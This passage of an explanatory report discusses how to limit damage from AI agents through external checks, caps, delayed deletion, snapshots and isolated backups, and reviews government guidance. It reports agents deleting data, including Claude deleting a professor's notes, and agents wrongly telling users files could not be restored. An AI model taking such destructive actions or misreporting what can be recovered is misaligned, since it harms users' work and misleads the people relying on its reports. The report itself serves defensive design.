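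This is good evidence for putting the checks outside the model, but it doesn't show how well the software would do against attackers who study it and keep trying. Even if the test attacks were typical of real ones, a system that misses 1% of attacks would have about a 6% chance of blocking all 280.

The test also used deliberate attacks, which can be easier to detect than mistakes. A program can recognise an attempt to upload a password file. But if two customers have the same name and the agent refunds the wrong one, the request looks normal. Separating proposal from execution restricts the agent to permitted kinds of change but doesn't ensure that those changes are correct.

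Fokou's design lets an agent's proposals take effect without a person approving each one, although the paper's subtitle, "Why AI Agents That Think Must Never Act", sounds like an argument for keeping agents out of critical systems. A company that adopted the design would still be giving the agent write access, through a channel that blocks some requests. The design is therefore closer to Google's AI Operator than to a system in which agents only advise.

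### Caps and delayed deletion

Spending and rate caps limit how much an agent can do before anyone notices a problem. Suppose the stolen-card agent can pay refunds of up to $50, and staff check its work every eight hours. If a fault makes it pay one refund a second, it could give away $1.44 million between checks. A cap of 20 refunds an hour would limit the loss to $8,000. But if the bank runs 100 copies of the agent, each with its own cap, a fault they all share could cost $800,000, so the copies also need a joint cap.

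A cap also has to limit the right quantity. In the September 2026 incident, the agent could start its deletion script with a single command, so a limit on tool calls would have made no difference. A limit of 100 deleted files, enforced by the file system, would have stopped the script almost immediately. No rate cap helps when the first action does all the damage, and some caps can cause harm. For example, a limit on server restarts could stop an agent halfway through repairing an outage.

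With delayed deletion, a system first hides a file or database, then erases it after a set time. Railway's 48-hour delay is long enough to notice that a busy website's database is missing, because users complain within minutes. For a file that someone opens once a month, there is only about a 7% chance that anyone will look for it within 48 hours.

The agent also must not be able to shorten the delay or empty the trash. Even then, the delay protects only against deletion. If an agent replaces a document's contents with a blank page, there is nothing in the trash to restore.

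### Snapshots before each change

A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment, and it protects against overwriting as well as deletion. Fokou's software takes one before each destructive action so that it can undo any action the checks wrongly allow. Restoring a snapshot loses much less work than restoring a nightly backup. If a company backs up its data at 2 am and an agent wrecks the data at 11 pm, restoring the backup also erases 21 hours of other people's work.

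A snapshot is useful only if it includes the files that the action actually affects. In the September incident, a snapshot of the old mirror alone would have saved files nobody needed and missed the live files the mirror linked to. The software could avoid this by saving the whole disk, but that would take much more storage and time.

A snapshot also covers only the systems the company controls. The agents in Fokou's design can call outside services, and a saved copy of the user's computer won't restore a record that an agent deleted at another company.

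Restoring one system can also make it inconsistent with others. Suppose an agent pays a customer a $200 refund and records the payment, and the company then restores its database to an earlier snapshot to undo an unrelated mistake. The record disappears, but the customer still has the money. The agent may see an unpaid refund and pay it again.

Jarmak describes a remedy for a similar problem, in which an agent crashes after taking an outside action, such as a payment, but before recording it. The software saves an identifier for the action before starting it. Any retry uses the same identifier, so the payment service can recognise the request and return the earlier result. For this to work after a rollback too, the company has to store the identifiers where the rollback won't erase them.

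### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup is of little use if the same mistake can destroy both it and the original. Jarmak advises keeping the means of recovery outside the area that one failure can affect, and warns that a successful recovery test can be misleading, because staff may have restored the data with a credential that an attacker or an agent could also use to delete the backups.

A loss in November 2026 shows how much recovery depends on the backup. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reports that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of course notes and could not restore them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* describes the loss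 as a full year of constitutional law notes.

Claude was wrong that the files couldn't be recovered. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Dropbox had kept earlier versions and Baude got everything back. Replit's agent had made the same mistake when it told Jason Lemkin that he couldn't restore his database. Users should therefore check for backups even if the agent says there are none.

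Cross adds that the version history helped because Claude could not reach it. An ordinary synchronised folder might not have helped, because such services usually copy a deletion to every device. If Baude had also let Claude control a browser logged in to Dropbox, Claude might have been able to delete the history too.

The other loss was the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). On 14 October, the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, had reported that the production company Mastiff gave an AI agent access to its server and that the agent deleted the finished edit. TV4 at first said the cause was unclear and later blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an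 Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026).

The case is therefore weak evidence about agents but useful evidence about recovery. TV4 said the main problem was a backup that didn't work. The original footage survived, so Mastiff could edit the season again, but TV4 had to move the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026).

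Baude got the files back because a separate service had kept usable copies. Mastiff presumably also thought it had a backup. The only way to be sure that a backup works is to restore something from it. Jarmak recommends deliberately interrupting an agent's work at five stages, from before it starts to after it finishes, to check that it recovers each time without repeating any outside action.

### Where recovery ends

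Even a perfect backup restores only the company's own systems and can't change what recipients have already read. Restoring a mail system to the previous day might also erase the record of what the agent sent, so the company wouldn't know whom to contact with a correction. It can avoid this by keeping a log of sent messages outside the mail system.

When an agent discloses private data, the company may be able to make some of it useless, for example by changing a password or issuing a new card number, but it can't do this for a patient's medical history.

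Decisions about people are easy to change in a database, but the people affected may already have acted on them. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage can approve it a week later, but by then the seller may have accepted another offer. The bank can pay compensation, which reduces the harm but doesn't give the buyer the house.

Physical effects can be the most serious, and some can't be reversed. Optus could restore emergency calling, but it couldn't undo the three deaths linked to the outage. Nor can anyone unmix two chemicals in a laboratory or withdraw an excessive dose once a volunteer has taken it.

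In these cases, backups do little and permissions matter most, which fits Nagaraj and Lee's result that only prevention reduces losses nobody can recover. Permissions can stop such actions altogether, but only by blocking useful ones too. For example, barring an agent from sending email prevents wrong messages but also stops it from answering customers. A company that wants the agent to answer customers has to accept some risk or have a person approve each message.

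### What governments advise and what companies do

Six cyber agencies from the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents on 1 May 2026. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). A summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, adds that organisations should build in security controls from the start and deploy agents gradually, beginning with lower-risk tasks.

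The guidance supports parts of both views. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks, as the agencies also recommend, would keep them from changing most critical systems. But the warning against broad access still allows narrow access, and the advice to deploy agents progressively implies that they may take on riskier work later. Some organisations have already gone further than the agencies advise. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) notes in its version of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI*, that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

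In April 2026, US banking regulators issued guidance on managing the risks of models, but Hsu and colleagues point out that it excludes generative AI and agents.

There seems to be no public measurement of how many organisations apply these limits. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that about 80% of the tool calls in its sample came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. That estimate counts calls rather than organisations, and a single approval prompt would count as a safeguard. Fokou cites more than 21,000 exposed installations of OpenClaw, which shows that many people run agents without adequate protection, but the figure doesn't give their share of all users.

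A survey might be unreliable, because companies don't always know what their agents can do. Hsu and colleagues report that many financial institutions struggle to say which agents they have in production and what those agents are allowed to do. At the bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents. An executive could answer in good faith that the company applies least privilege while some of its agents hold credentials that can delete a database.

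Auditors could get a better answer by comparing each agent's credentials with its task. Hsu and colleagues propose a tool that would read a company's documents and settings and list any conflicts without running the agent. They expect it to be cheap enough to use on every agent a company has. The tool would still miss powerful tokens left in unrelated files, unless the auditors searched for those too.
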